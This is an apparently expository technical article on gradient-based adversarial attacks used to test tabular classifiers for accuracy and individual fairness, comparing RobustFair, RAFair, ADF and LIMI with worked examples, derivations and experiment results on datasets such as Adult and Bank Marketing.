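Here g and g′ are the loss gradients for the individual and the counterpart, both computed with the individual's label y. RobustFair and RAFair use a fixed step size s, so the attacker only decides whether to raise, lower or keep each feature.

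A change in feature i moves both losses in the same direction if gᵢ and g′ᵢ have the same sign, and in opposite directions if they have opposite signs. A false fair result requires both losses to rise, so the attack moves only the features whose signs agree, along sign(gᵢ). A true biased result requires the counterpart's loss to rise without the individual's, so the attack moves only the features whose signs disagree, along −sign(gᵢ). For a false biased result, the attack moves those same features along sign(gᵢ).

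| Attack | Features it moves | Direction | Individual's loss | Counterpart's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fair | signs agree | sign(gᵢ) | rises | rises |
| True biased | signs disagree | −sign(gᵢ) | falls | rises |
| False biased | signs disagree | sign(gᵢ) | rises | falls |

After each step, RAFair returns the record to the allowed set, recomputes the gradients and repeats. Moving along −sign(gᵢ) where the signs agree would lower both losses, and Li and colleagues use this fourth combination to correct wrong or unequal predictions.

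A fast gradient sign method (FGSM) step against the individual moves every feature along sign(gᵢ), which is the same as taking the false fair and false biased steps together. If no gradient component is zero, an FGSM step against the counterpart is the false fair step plus the true biased step. RAFair thus splits each of these ordinary accuracy attacks into a part that moves the pair together and a part that moves it apart.

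The split has a cost. Under the biased rules, each feature has to move both losses the right way on its own. A feature that would raise the counterpart's loss a great deal and the individual's only slightly stays where it is, even though moving it would help. A less strict attacker could aim for the largest gap between the two losses:

Δl(v′) − Δl(v) ≈ Σᵢ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ) δᵢ

The best step of size s for this aim is δᵢ = s · sign(g′ᵢ − gᵢ). This step has the same direction as the true biased rule where the signs of gᵢ and g′ᵢ disagree, and it still moves the feature where they agree, unless gᵢ and g′ᵢ are equal.

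The text version of the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF) contains a step of this kind. Zhang and colleagues adapt HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible word swap would change the loss. They compute this estimate for both texts and choose the swap with the largest absolute difference between the two estimates, so the choice doesn't depend on which of the two people ends up with the wrong prediction.

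ADF's rule for tabular data is identical to the false fair rule, a resemblance that *RobustFair* points out. The same rule can serve both attacks, even though ADF searches for unequal predictions and the false fair attack for equal ones, because one record usually crosses the decision boundary before the other. The result therefore depends as much on when the search stops as on its direction. ADF stops at the first step where the predictions differ, while RobustFair and RAFair run for a fixed number of steps, which can take both records across the boundary.

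### Which counterpart supplies the second gradient

A person can have hundreds of counterparts, but the sign rules use the gradient g′ of only one. ADF takes the counterpart whose output differs most from the individual's. RobustFair and RAFair take the one with the largest absolute gradient, on the grounds that a change to the record will shift that counterpart's loss the most.

For a model with two labels, 0 and 1, that outputs a score z and turns it into a probability P of label 1 with the logistic function, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

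gᵢ = (P − y) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor P − y is the model's error on the record, and ∂z/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score. If the slopes are similar for all counterparts, the counterpart with the largest error has the largest gradient. Choosing that counterpart works well for the true biased attack, which needs a prediction that is easy to make wrong. The false biased attack needs the counterpart's prediction to stay correct, so the same choice is a poor one because it starts with the prediction closest to becoming wrong.

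In the false fair attack, the choice does not determine whether the attack succeeds. On Adult, the model has to be wrong about all 710 versions of a person, but each step uses only two of them. A search may make those two predictions wrong and leave some of the other 708 right, which makes the result false biased.

### When a gradient is zero

A gradient component in a neural network can be exactly zero when every neuron the feature feeds into is inactive, or when the model is so confident that the computer rounds its probability to 1. Small nonzero gradients are less of a problem for these attacks, because the rules use only the gradient's sign and always take a full step.

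RobustFair treats zero as a third sign, different from plus and minus. If exactly one of gᵢ and g′ᵢ is zero, the signs disagree and both biased attacks move the feature. The direction comes from gᵢ unless gᵢ is the zero:

- True biased: −sign(gᵢ) if gᵢ ≠ 0, otherwise sign(g′ᵢ).
- False biased: sign(gᵢ) if gᵢ ≠ 0, otherwise −sign(g′ᵢ).

These directions match sign(g′ᵢ − gᵢ) and sign(gᵢ − g′ᵢ), so the difference formula covers the zero cases without a special rule. RAFair's pseudocode omits the fallback, so when gᵢ is zero, the direction is zero and the feature does not move.

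Suppose a bank's model counts savings in favour of men but ignores them for women, and the attacker wants a true biased result starting from a woman who would repay. The loss gradient for savings is zero for her and negative for her male copy. RobustFair lowers the savings, which raises his loss without changing hers, as a true biased result requires. RAFair leaves the savings unchanged, so it misses this way of raising only his loss.

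Starting from the man, both attacks raise the savings. This makes his approval more secure but has no effect on his female copy, so the step is wasted. In the false biased attack, by contrast, a step helps when the individual's gradient is the nonzero one, because only then does the individual's loss rise.

If both components are zero, the signs agree and sign(gᵢ) is zero, so none of the three attacks moves the feature. If every component is zero, the attacks cannot change the record at all. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk in NeuronFair by starting from a hidden layer, which shortens the chain of derivatives back to the input.

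### A worked example

Take a model with two ordinary features and one sensitive attribute a. Its score is

z = x₁ + x₂ for a = 0

z = x₁ − x₂ for a = 1

The model predicts the positive class when z is above 0. If x₂ were the number of children, a hiring model that rewarded fathers and penalised mothers would behave like this.

The individual has a = 0, x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.1 and the true label 1, so the scores are 0.6 for the individual and 0.4 for the counterpart. Both predictions are right. The corresponding probabilities are 65% and 60%, and the gradient formula gives

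g = (−0.35, −0.35)

g′ = (−0.40, +0.40)

The signs agree on x₁ and disagree on x₂. The false fair attack therefore lowers x₁, the true biased attack raises x₂ and the false biased attack lowers x₂. These signs stay the same wherever the record moves, because the true label is 1 and the slopes of the score are constant. The table shows each attack in steps of 0.1.

| Attack | Change per step | Steps | Individual's score | Counterpart's score | Cell reached |
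|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | true fair |
| True biased | x₂ rises | 5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | true biased |
| False biased | x₂ falls | 7 | −0.1 | 1.1 | false biased |
| False fair | x₁ falls | 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | true biased |
| False fair | x₁ falls | 7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | false fair |

(One step before each of the four results, the score that decides the case is exactly 0, on the boundary itself.)

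The two biased attacks widen the gap between the scores from 0.2 to 1.2. The false fair attack leaves the gap at 0.2 and moves both scores down together. After five steps of this attack, the counterpart has crossed the boundary and the individual has not, so the pair is true biased. Two more steps produce a different kind of failure. RAFair stores the record from every step, so a run in false fair mode can also collect biased pairs. The attacker therefore has to classify each stored record by its predictions, not by the mode that produced it.

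Solving the problems as RAFair states them would have taken fewer steps here. An ordinary accuracy attack on the individual lowers both features and reaches scores of −0.2 and 0.4, a false biased pair, in four steps instead of seven. An ordinary attack on the counterpart lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and reaches 0.6 and −0.2, a true biased pair, in three steps instead of five. If each feature could change by at most 0.3, the attack on the counterpart would still find the true biased pair, but the sign rule would not.

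The plain attacks succeed in this example because the two changes cancel in the other person's score. In the loan model they don't cancel, so after the same attack on the woman, the model refuses both applicants. The sign rules restrict the attack somewhat but protect the other person's prediction, at least as far as the linear approximation holds.

### Why the biased rules stall on a linear model

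The protection fails in another way on simple models. Neither *RobustFair* nor the RAFair paper mentions this limit, but it takes a few lines to derive.

Let the model be a logistic regression with score

z = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ + u(a)

where u(a) is the contribution of the sensitive attributes. The slope of the score with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, whatever the value of a. With P and P′ as the probabilities of label 1 for the individual and the counterpart, the gradients are

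gᵢ = (P − y) · wᵢ

g′ᵢ = (P′ − y) · wᵢ

Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so both errors are negative if y is 1 and positive if y is 0. Therefore gᵢ and g′ᵢ have the same sign on every feature, or are both zero where wᵢ is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted in 2014 that in logistic regression, the sign of the loss gradient depends only on the weights once the label is fixed.

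The true biased and false biased rules select features on which the two people's gradient signs disagree. In a logistic regression there are no such features, so these rules never change the record. RobustFair's fallback does not help, because a gradient that is zero for one person is also zero for the other.

In the loan model, for example, the man's gradient is −0.33 for income, −0.27 for savings and +0.40 for the amount, and the woman's has the same three signs. If the attacker starts from the man and looks for a true biased result, RAFair changes no features and finds no such result. Yet a step of 0.2 in each money feature is enough to make the bank approve him and refuse her.

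A count of zero from the biased attacks could therefore be misleading. If the bank raised the weight on being a man from 0.4 to 4, gender would dominate most decisions, but the biased rules still could not move any record. The attacks would find only pairs whose predictions differed at the start.

The false fair rule does move on a logistic regression, where it is the ordinary FGSM step. With steps of 0.01 in the loan model, the woman's score turns negative at step 11 and the man's at step 24. Between those two points, the search passes through more than a dozen biased pairs. Anyone testing a linear model with these rules should therefore run the false fair attack with small steps and check every record along the way.

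The same argument applies to any two-label model of this kind, not only logistic regression. The errors P − y and P′ − y share a sign, so the signs of gᵢ and g′ᵢ can disagree only if the signs of the slopes ∂z/∂xᵢ do. A nonlinear network whose score is h(x) + u(a) has equal slopes for both people, so it also stalls the biased rules completely. For these rules to work, the sensitive attribute has to interact with another feature strongly enough that the feature helps one person while it harms the other or leaves the other unaffected. If extra income helps men twice as much as women, the slopes differ in size but agree in sign, so the interaction is not enough.

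Changing the loss function does not remove the limit. Squared error multiplies each gradient by the positive factor 2P(1 − P), which does not change the gradient's signs. A linear model with three or more labels can avoid the limit, because its loss gradient combines the weights of several labels in proportions that depend on the sensitive attribute.

### How often the signs disagree in practice

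Many neural networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the score is piecewise linear. Changing someone's age or gender can switch some of these units on or off and put the two records on pieces with different slopes. A network can therefore have the interactions that the biased rules require, but it isn't guaranteed to have them.

Li and colleagues tested whether each attack moves the two losses in the intended directions, using a six-layer network trained on Bank Marketing, a dataset of 45,211 bank clients in which age is the sensitive attribute. For one client and a counterpart, they traced both losses through 50 steps of size 0.01 under each attack. The false fair attack raised both losses. The true biased attack lowered the client's loss and raised the counterpart's, and the false biased attack did the reverse. They then ran the attacks from 100 seeds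 and fitted a straight line to the median loss as a function of the step number. The slopes of these lines indicate that the losses moved in the intended directions for most pairs.

If the signs had agreed on every feature, the biased attacks could not have moved these records. But the test checks only the trend of the losses, so a client whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as a success for the direction even though the model's prediction is still right.

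A later finding suggests that disagreement between whole records is less common than disagreement on single features. Li, Ma and colleagues measure the effect of a finite change δ on the model's output f in two parts:

- The perturbation impact index is |f(v + δ) − f(v)| / ‖δ‖, the size of the effect relative to the size of the change.
- The perturbation impact direction is the sign of f(v + δ) − f(v).

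They report that wrong or unequal predictions often arise when similar people share the direction but differ sharply in the index, so one crosses the decision boundary much earlier. This is compatible with the Bank Marketing result, since two people can respond in opposite ways to a change in one feature and in the same way to a change in several. But it means many unequal predictions come from changes that push both people the same way, and the biased rules avoid those changes.

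One applicant can cross the decision threshold before the other even without a difference in sensitivity. In the loan model, the step of 0.2 lowers the woman's approval probability by 14.9 percentage points and the man's by 14.3, so the two are almost equally sensitive. She crosses the 50% threshold first only because she started closer to it.

### Writing both predictions into the objective

Li, Ma and colleagues also replace RAFair's three problems with objectives that state what should happen to each person. Let ȳ be a wrong label. The attacker minimises one of these sums over the allowed changes:

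- True biased: l(y, f(v)) + l(ȳ, f(v′))
- False biased: l(ȳ, f(v)) + l(y, f(v′))
- False fair: l(ȳ, f(v)) + l(ȳ, f(v′))

v and v′ are the records after the change. The true biased objective is small only if the model is right about the individual and wrong about the counterpart, so it no longer needs a separate rule to protect the individual's prediction. The false fair objective uses the same ȳ for both people, which also rules out giving them two different wrong labels. A later version for text puts signed weights on the two losses instead.

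At each step, the attack adds the gradients of the two terms and picks the feature whose total is largest in absolute value. It then gives that feature the same new value in both records, chosen from a list of realistic values. In the worked example, the gradient of the true biased objective at the start is 0.24 for x₁ and −0.95 for x₂, so the attack raises x₂ to reduce the objective. For the false biased objective, the gradient is 0.24 for x₁ and 1.05 for x₂, so the attack lowers x₂. For the false fair objective, it is 1.24 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂, so the attack lowers x₁. All three changes agree with the sign rules here.

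On a linear model they do not, and the new objectives are better. For a logistic regression with y = 1, the gradient of the true biased objective is

(P + P′ − 1) · w

In the loan model with the man as the individual, P + P′ is 1.24. The gradient is not zero, and lowering both scores reduces the objective. Once P + P′ falls below 1, the gradient changes sign and the search reverses direction. The minimum is at scores of 0.20 for him and −0.20 for her, in the middle of the band where the bank treats the two differently. Raising the loan amount by 0.42 standard deviations is enough to reach this minimum.

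An attack that follows the looser rule of maximising the gap between the two losses does not stop in that band. In the loan model, the gap keeps growing as both scores fall, so an attacker who used this rule without checking the predictions would end up with two refusals.

Even the two-term objectives cannot produce a failure that the model does not have. The false biased objective has the same gradient, (P + P′ − 1) · w, so it leads to the same pair. With the man as the individual, an attacker seeking a false biased result wants the bank to refuse him and approve his female copy. No such pair exists, because his score is always 0.4 higher than hers. The search still settles in the middle of the band and returns a man whom the bank approves and a woman whom it refuses.

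## Running the search and deciding the true label of a changed record

The sign rules turn two loss gradients into a single step. To run a full attack, the attacker must also choose the starting records, the size and number of steps, and a way to judge the resulting records. Judging them is the hardest part because it requires knowing the true label of a changed record, which doesn't describe a real person.

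### The search in order

An attack in the style of RAFair runs as follows:

1. Group the test data into clusters and draw seeds from each one. Note each seed's cell in the fairness confusion matrix before changing anything.
2. Compute the loss gradient for every counterpart of the record, and pick the counterpart with the largest absolute gradient.
3. Compare the signs of g and g′, and apply the rule for the chosen mode: true biased, false biased or false fair.
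4. Move the selected features by the step size and project the record into the allowed set.
5. Store the new record and go back to step 2 until the step limit.
6. Decide the true label of every stored record, run the model on the record and all its counterparts, and note the cell.

The settings below come from the main experiments with each tool.

| Choice | ADF and EIDIG | RobustFair | RAFair |
|---|---|---|---|
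| Seeds | up to 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Counterpart | output differs most | largest absolute gradient | largest absolute gradient |
| Step size | one category | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps per seed | up to 10 global, then up to 1,000 local trials around each find | 10 global, 10 local | 20 |
| Limits | clip each feature to its range | none in the pseudocode | project into the allowed set |
| Label of a changed record | vote of other models | inferred from the loss | the seed's label |

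The seeds need to be checked separately. In the ordinary networks that Li, Wu and Su measured, about 17% of predictions were wrong or biased before any attack. A seed with such a prediction reveals a fault in the model that the perturbation did not cause.

In RobustFair, Li and colleagues pick the counterpart by adding up the absolute derivatives over all features, including the sensitive ones, which the attack never changes. This requires a gradient for every version of the record at each step. An Adult record has 710 versions, so running one mode for 20 steps on each of 200 seeds takes about 2.8 million gradients. ADF needs only two gradients per step because it picks the counterpart using the model's outputs.

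The effect of a step of 0.01 depends on the scale of the features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, twenty steps can move it by a fifth of its range. Weekly working hours on Adult run from 1 to 99, so a fifth is about 20 hours, the difference between a full-time and a part-time job. If the features are whole-number codes for categories, the same twenty steps move a code by 0.2, and rounding restores the original code. ADF avoids this problem by moving in whole categories. Zhang and colleagues warn that too large a step can miss discriminatory records, especially in the local phase, while too small a step makes them hard to find in the global phase.

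ADF and EIDIG can limit the global search to ten steps because their steps are large. According to Wang and colleagues, the search takes fewer than five steps to reach a discriminatory record from most seeds that have one nearby.

An auditor who cannot see the gradients can estimate them. Wang and colleagues add an amount h to one feature at a time and divide the change in the output by h. They put all the altered copies into one batch, so the estimate takes two passes through the model however many features there are. They tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. At 10⁻⁶ and below, the search did worse than ADF, while above 10⁻⁵ it performed about as well as EIDIG with real gradients. They recommend h = 1 for categorical data, the smallest change such data allow.

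### RobustFair's two phases

RobustFair's global phase changes all the selected features at once and keeps every resulting record, whether or not it is a failure. The local phase then changes one feature at a time in each stored record. Every local change starts from the stored record, so ten local steps produce ten near neighbours instead of one distant record. From 100 seeds, ten global steps yield up to 1,000 records per mode, and ten local steps around each of those yield up to 10,000 more.

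The order of the local changes is unclear. The pseudocode starts with the features that have the smallest absolute derivatives, to change the predictions as little as possible, but the description of the experiments gives the opposite order. On Bank Marketing, which has 15 non-sensitive features, ten local steps leave out the five most influential features under the first order and the five least influential under the second.

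Li and colleagues also ran the global and local phases separately from the same seeds. Averaged over four datasets, ten global steps produced 1,644 records, 571 of them biased, and ten local steps produced 300 records, 228 of them biased. The global phase found more biased records, but a larger share of the records from the local phase, which RAFair lacks, were biased.

### Staying inside the allowed set

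Li and colleagues added the projection in RAFair. Suppose each feature may move by at most ε from its value sᵢ in the seed and must also stay between its lowest and highest possible values. The projection then clips feature i to the interval

[ max(lowᵢ, sᵢ − ε), min(highᵢ, sᵢ + ε) ]

The interval must be measured from the seed. If the attacker measures ε from the previous step, the record can move farther from the seed with each step. RobustFair does not clip to such an interval, but its ten global steps and one local change keep every feature within 0.11 of its seed value. A feature that starts at the edge of its range can still end up outside that range.

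The final check must come after any clipping or rounding, because either can undo a failure. It must also test the counterparts one by one, not just the one that supplied g′, until one gets a different prediction or none is left.

### Why the number of counterparts matters

RobustFair and RAFair treat all the sensitive attributes of a dataset jointly, which gives the datasets very different numbers of versions per person.

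| Dataset | Sensitive attributes (number of values) | Versions of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | age (77) | 77 |
| German Credit | gender (2), age (51) | 102 |
| Adult | gender (2), age (71), race (5) | 710 |
| COMPAS | gender (2), age (71), race (6) | 852 |

An Adult record has 709 counterparts that could get a different prediction, while a Bank Marketing record has 76. If each counterpart independently had a 0.1% chance of a different prediction, the two models would be equally sensitive to any single change. But about 51% of Adult records would be biased, compared with only 7% of Bank Marketing records.

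The real effect is smaller because the chances are not independent. A model that approves a 41-year-old will nearly always approve the same person at 42. In a model like the loan example, where each sensitive attribute adds a fixed amount to the score, only the distance between the highest and lowest scores matters, not the number of versions. If gender can shift the score by 0.4, race by 0.3 and age by 0.5, the three together create a band 1.2 wide in which some pair of versions gets different decisions. With age alone, the band is 0.5 wide. Recording age in years instead of decades adds many versions but hardly widens the band, whereas adding race as a sensitive attribute widens it considerably.

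For a six-layer network on Adult, Zhang and colleagues found that 3.1% of randomly drawn records were discriminatory for gender, 9.8% for race and 10.9% for age. If all three attributes may change together, the share is at least 10.9%. It can exceed the sum of the three shares because some records change label only when two attributes change at once.

A higher share of biased results on Adult than on Bank Marketing is therefore weak evidence that the Adult model is less fair. The same count also makes false fair results rarer on Adult. It is safer to compare models on the same dataset, or to use one sensitive attribute at a time.

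### Keeping the old label

RAFair gives every changed record the label of its seed. Attacks on image classifiers do the same, and the assumption is easy to defend there because anyone can see that an altered picture of a 3 is still a 3. An altered loan application can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell by looking at it whether the applicant would repay.

The assumption that a small change preserves the true label is also less safe for tabular personal data than the small step size suggests, because the features help determine the label. In a loan application, an attack that raises the loss lowers income and savings and increases the loan amount, because the model has learned that such applicants repay less often. If the model is right, the attack moves the applicant in the direction in which the true label is most likely to change.

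Suppose the loan model's probabilities are exactly right. The FGSM step of 0.2 lowers the woman's chance of repaying from 57% to 43%. "Refuse" is now the better prediction for the changed record, but an attack that keeps the old label counts it as the model's error.

This problem affects the three modes differently. The false fair and false biased attacks raise the individual's loss, so each step weakens the case for the old label. The true biased attack lowers the individual's loss, so it moves the features in a direction that supports the label, at least according to how the model treats that individual. An auditor can similarly allow only changes that should strengthen the case for the label, such as a higher income for someone who would repay. If the model then refuses the applicant, the old label is a good reason to call the refusal wrong.

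Li and colleagues (2026) warn that fairness tests can change the true label of the records they generate, and they assume a constant label only for the datasets in that paper.

### Letting other models vote

Training a model on discriminatory records requires labels for them, which ADF and EIDIG take from a vote among several other models. Ma and colleagues follow them, with a logistic regression, a support vector classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network as the voters. (Four voters can tie, so the method also needs a rule for two against two.)

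Unlike the old label, a vote can change when the record does. If the attack halves an applicant's income, the vote may well switch to "refuse". But the voting models were all trained on the same data as the model under test. If their errors were independent, five models that are each right 85% of the time would be right 97% of the time by majority vote. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. If the data contains a past bias against women, the vote will probably repeat it.

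The vote can depend on the sensitive attribute. If most of the voters score men higher than otherwise identical women, they may label the woman "refuse" and her male copy "approve", which contradicts the premise that both have the same true label. Training the voters without the sensitive attributes removes this contradiction, though the voters can still use proxies such as postcodes.

### Inferring the label from the loss

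RobustFair calculates the label of the changed record. Li and colleagues present this as the first method for estimating the ground truth after a perturbation. They start from the linear approximation of the loss:

l(yₚ, f(vₚ)) ≈ l(y, f(v)) + g · (vₚ − v)

Here v is the old record, vₚ the changed one and yₚ the unknown new label, while f stands for the model's probability of label 1. The right-hand side contains only known quantities. With squared error as the loss, solving for yₚ gives two candidates:

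yₚ = f(vₚ) ± √| (y − f(v))² + g · (vₚ − v) |

RobustFair takes the candidate closer to the old label y.

For a record with y = 1, f(v) = 0.8 and f(vₚ) = 0.7, the loss on the original record is 0.2² = 0.04. The loss rises by about 0.4 per unit fall in the output, so a fall of 0.1 adds about 0.04, giving an estimated loss of 0.08 for the changed record. The square root of 0.08 is 0.283, so the candidate labels are 0.7 + 0.283 = 0.983 and 0.7 − 0.283 = 0.417. RobustFair returns 0.983.

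That is almost exactly the old label, and the reason is general. The following derivation does not come from *RobustFair*.

1. Hold the label at y and follow the loss from v to vₚ. If f is smooth, then (y − f(vₚ))² = (y − f(v))² + g · (vₚ − v) + R, where the remainder R is of second order in the size of the change.
2. The expression under RobustFair's square root is therefore (y − f(vₚ))² − R.
3. For small R, its root is about |y − f(vₚ)| − R / (2|y − f(vₚ)|).
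4. Adding this root to f(vₚ) or subtracting it, and keeping the candidate nearer to y, gives y with an error of about R / (2|y − f(vₚ)|).

In the example, the exact loss for label 1 is 0.09, so R is 0.01 and the predicted error is 0.01/0.6, or 0.017. If ten equal steps produce the same fall from 0.8 to 0.7, the errors add up to only 0.002 and the inferred label is 0.998. Smaller steps bring the inferred label closer to the label originally put into the formula.

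The formula cannot detect a change in the true label because it uses only the model's loss gradient g, which is computed with the label held fixed. If the label could change too, the total derivative would need another term, (∂l/∂y) · Δy, and leaving it out assumes that Δy is zero. Another loss function would not help, since the approximation would still hold the label fixed.

With large steps, the formula does return other values, but they reflect the curvature of the loss. Suppose one step moves the output in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.05. The inferred label is then 0.35, which rounds to 0, so the model's reversed prediction counts as correct. A rise from 0.8 to 0.95 gives an inferred label of 1.09, which is above the highest possible label.

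RobustFair's labels are therefore RAFair's labels with a small numerical error, at least for steps of 0.01, so dropping the calculation did not make RAFair's labels worse. The meaningful choice is between keeping the old label and using outside evidence, such as a vote of other models or a loan officer's review of a sample of the changed records.

### Records that could not exist

Asking for the true label of a changed record assumes that the record describes a person who could exist. Gradient steps often produce records that don't, because they treat every column as a number that can move freely.

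- A category can become a fraction. If separate columns encode marital status, a step can produce someone who is 0.93 married and 0.07 divorced. The model still returns an output, but no application form could contain such a record.
- Two fields can contradict each other. Adult has a field for family role, with "husband" as one of its values. Changing only the gender of a married man produces a female husband, before the attack has moved anything.
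- A sensitive attribute can clash with a person's history. German Credit records how long applicants have held their present job. The 19-year-old copy of someone with more than seven years in the job would have started before the age of 13.

The last two examples come from the counterparts, so a smaller step size does not prevent them. They matter because a record counts as biased if even one counterpart gets a different label. If a model labels the 19-year-old counterpart differently because its training data contained no such combination, the test reports age bias, even though every plausible counterpart may have received the same label.

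Invented records can also mislead an auditor about how often a model discriminates. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a network on Adult with invented records and with real ones, and the invented records made the model look fairer than it was for real people. For age, 10.7% of randomly generated records were discriminatory, compared with 26.9% of the records in the dataset. For race, the shares were 7.1% and 16.3%.

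### Latent Imitator's search for natural records

Xiao and colleagues designed their tool, LIMI, to avoid unrealistic records, such as a 10-year-old with an approved loan. LIMI uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator learns to turn a random vector z, called the latent vector, into a record that the second network cannot tell from a real one. LIMI searches among latent vectors instead of editing a record's features directly, so every candidate comes from the generator and tends to resemble the training data.

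The search has four stages:

1. LIMI draws a million latent vectors, generates a record from each and runs the model under test on it.
2. From the confident predictions, it fits a flat boundary w · z + b = 0 that separates the latent vectors of the two labels.
3. It moves each latent vector straight onto this boundary in one step. It also takes a point 0.3 to either side, because the flat boundary only approximates the model's real one.
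4. It generates a record from each of the three points, changes the sensitive attribute and stops at the first record whose label changes.

LIMI needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On the Adult dataset, it found an average of 56,637 discriminatory records with the fitted boundary and 8,418 with a random one, so most of its success comes from the second stage.

Xiao and colleagues measure naturalness by comparing the generated records with the original data. Half of their score measures how well the distribution of each column matches, and the other half measures how well the relationships between pairs of columns match. With gender as the sensitive attribute on Adult, LIMI scored 81%, ADF and NeuronFair 64% each, and AEQUITAS 51%. LIMI scored between 80% and 83% in all seven combinations of dataset and attribute, and no other tool exceeded 75%.

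This score describes a whole set of records, which can closely match the original averages and correlations and still contain a few impossible people. LIMI also changes the sensitive attribute of the copy after generation, and nothing ensures that the result is natural. A generator may also produce few members of small groups because its training data contains few of them, though a fairness test should not miss these groups.

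Li and colleagues use a simpler measure in *RobustFair*, the cosine similarity between a generated record and the nearest cluster centre. The averages for seven attacks range from 0.896 to 0.902, which is too narrow a range to rank them. The measure also would not detect inconsistent attributes, such as a husband recorded as female.

LIMI generates its records from random vectors, so they have no seed record whose label they could inherit. It can detect that two predictions differ, but it would need labels from another source to find false fair records.

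### Building the constraints into the attack

An attack on tabular data can enforce more than the range of each field, and the right method depends on the type of constraint.

Fields that cannot change, such as country of birth, should have a step size of zero. For categorical fields, the attacker can try each permitted value and keep the one that most improves the objective. The later attack by Li, Ma and colleagues works this way, choosing new values from a realistic list.

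Some fields are calculated from others. Suppose the bank's model also uses the ratio r of the loan amount to income. The attacker should then change income, recalculate r and use the total derivative

dl/d(income) = ∂l/∂(income) − (amount / income²) · ∂l/∂r

The second term can reverse the sign of the first. The sign rules may therefore select different features once the attack respects the calculation.

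For an inequality between ordinary fields, such as "years in the present job cannot exceed years in work", the attacker can project the record onto the nearest point that satisfies it. Subtracting a penalty for violations from a loss that the attack maximises is easier to program but allows small violations. Discarding impossible records at the end is the simplest method, though it may leave very few records.

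Constraints that involve a sensitive attribute need different treatment. Suppose years in work cannot exceed age minus 16. If the attack had to satisfy this for all of a person's counterparts, including the 17-year-old copy, nobody in the test could have worked for more than a year. Instead, the attacker has to drop the counterparts that violate the constraint, and compare a person with 25 years of work only with copies aged 41 or over. This leaves fewer counterparts, so results before and after the restriction are not comparable.

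### How a failed search shows in the output

Most faults in a search leave a trace in the stored records:

- If the biased attacks return the seeds unchanged, the sign rules have stalled, as they do on a linear model.
- If the losses change but the predictions do not, the steps are too small or too few.
- If pairs go from true fair to false fair in a single step, the step is too large and has skipped the biased records in between.
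- If failures disappear after rounding, they depended on fractional categories.
- If false fair records become false biased when the check covers more counterparts, the first check was incomplete.
- If the differing counterpart is nearly always the youngest or oldest copy, the model may be reacting to impossible combinations.
- If independent models or human reviewers side with the "wrong" predictions, the true label has probably changed.
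- If inferred labels drift away from 0 and 1, the steps are too large for the linear approximation.

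## Reading the results on tabular data

Li, Wu and their co-authors tested their attacks in two experiments on the same four datasets. In the RobustFair experiment, they counted the failing records that each tool generated from 100 people. In the RAFair experiment, they started from 200 people and measured how often predictions stayed correct, equal or both under attack. The results are good evidence that accuracy tests and fairness tests each miss a kind of failure, but weaker evidence that the new attacks find more failures than the old ones.

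### The RAFair experiment

The datasets are Adult (45,222 records), Bank Marketing (45,211), COMPAS (6,172) and German Credit (1,000). Li and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network on each. They ran each tool from 200 seeds, taking 20 steps of 0.01 from each seed, so RAFair could move a feature by at most 0.2.

The experiments on tabular data compare RAFair with two fairness tools, ADF and DICE, and two accuracy attacks, Auto Projected Gradient Descent (APGD) and Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size and keeps some momentum from earlier steps. ACG combines successive gradients to search in more varied directions.

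The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent. "Accurate" means robust accuracy, and "Fair" means robust individual fairness. The share that is both accurate and fair equals the "true fair" share.

| Attack | Accurate | Fair | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seeds) | 88.3 | 77.4 | 71.8 | 16.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| RAFair, true biased | 95.7 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
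| RAFair, false fair | 37.0 | 71.2 | 27.7 | 9.3 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| RAFair, false biased | 67.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 28.0 |
| RAFair, combined | 32.7 | 42.4 | 22.4 | 36.2 | 26.6 | 14.8 |
| APGD | 43.4 | 59.3 | 39.4 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 36.7 |
| ACG | 79.1 | 68.9 | 60.1 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| ADF | 68.4 | 58.2 | 46.9 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
| DICE | 86.7 | 78.7 | 72.2 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Each of the three attack modes produces more cases of the class it targets. The true biased attack raises accuracy by 7.4 points and lowers fairness by 7.3, so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the attack had improved the model. The false fair attack lowers accuracy by 51.3 points but fairness by only 6.2, so a fairness test would barely detect it.

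### Where the new failures came from

Before any attack, 28.2% of the seeds were wrong, biased or both. Li and colleagues illustrate a false fair result with an Adult record whose true label is 1. The network had predicted 0 for this record before they changed anything, so the change did not cause the mistake.

The starting shares matter most for the true biased attack. The true biased share grew by 12.3 percentage points, while true fair shrank by 4.9, false biased by 5.0 and false fair by 2.4. On net, three-fifths of the growth came from people for whom the model's prediction had been wrong. The attack lowers the individual's loss, which can correct a wrong prediction while a counterpart still gets a different one. The number of true fair predictions fell by about one in fifteen. These are net changes, so more people may have moved between the classes than the figures show.

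The false biased class grew by 21.9 points under the attack that targets it, and 9.2 of those points match a fall in true biased cases. The people behind those 9.2 points were probably already treated differently from a counterpart before the attack, and the attack moved the error onto them.

The false fair attack caused the most new damage. It cut the true fair share by 44.1 points (Li and colleagues write 49.1 in their text, which does not match their own figures) and tripled the false biased share to 19.5%. The increase in false biased cases is expected, since one correct prediction among hundreds of counterparts is enough to make a case false biased.

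### A plain accuracy attack finds more false biased cases

APGD, which does not take the counterparts into account, produced false biased results for 36.7% of instances, compared with 28.0% for the RAFair mode designed to find them.

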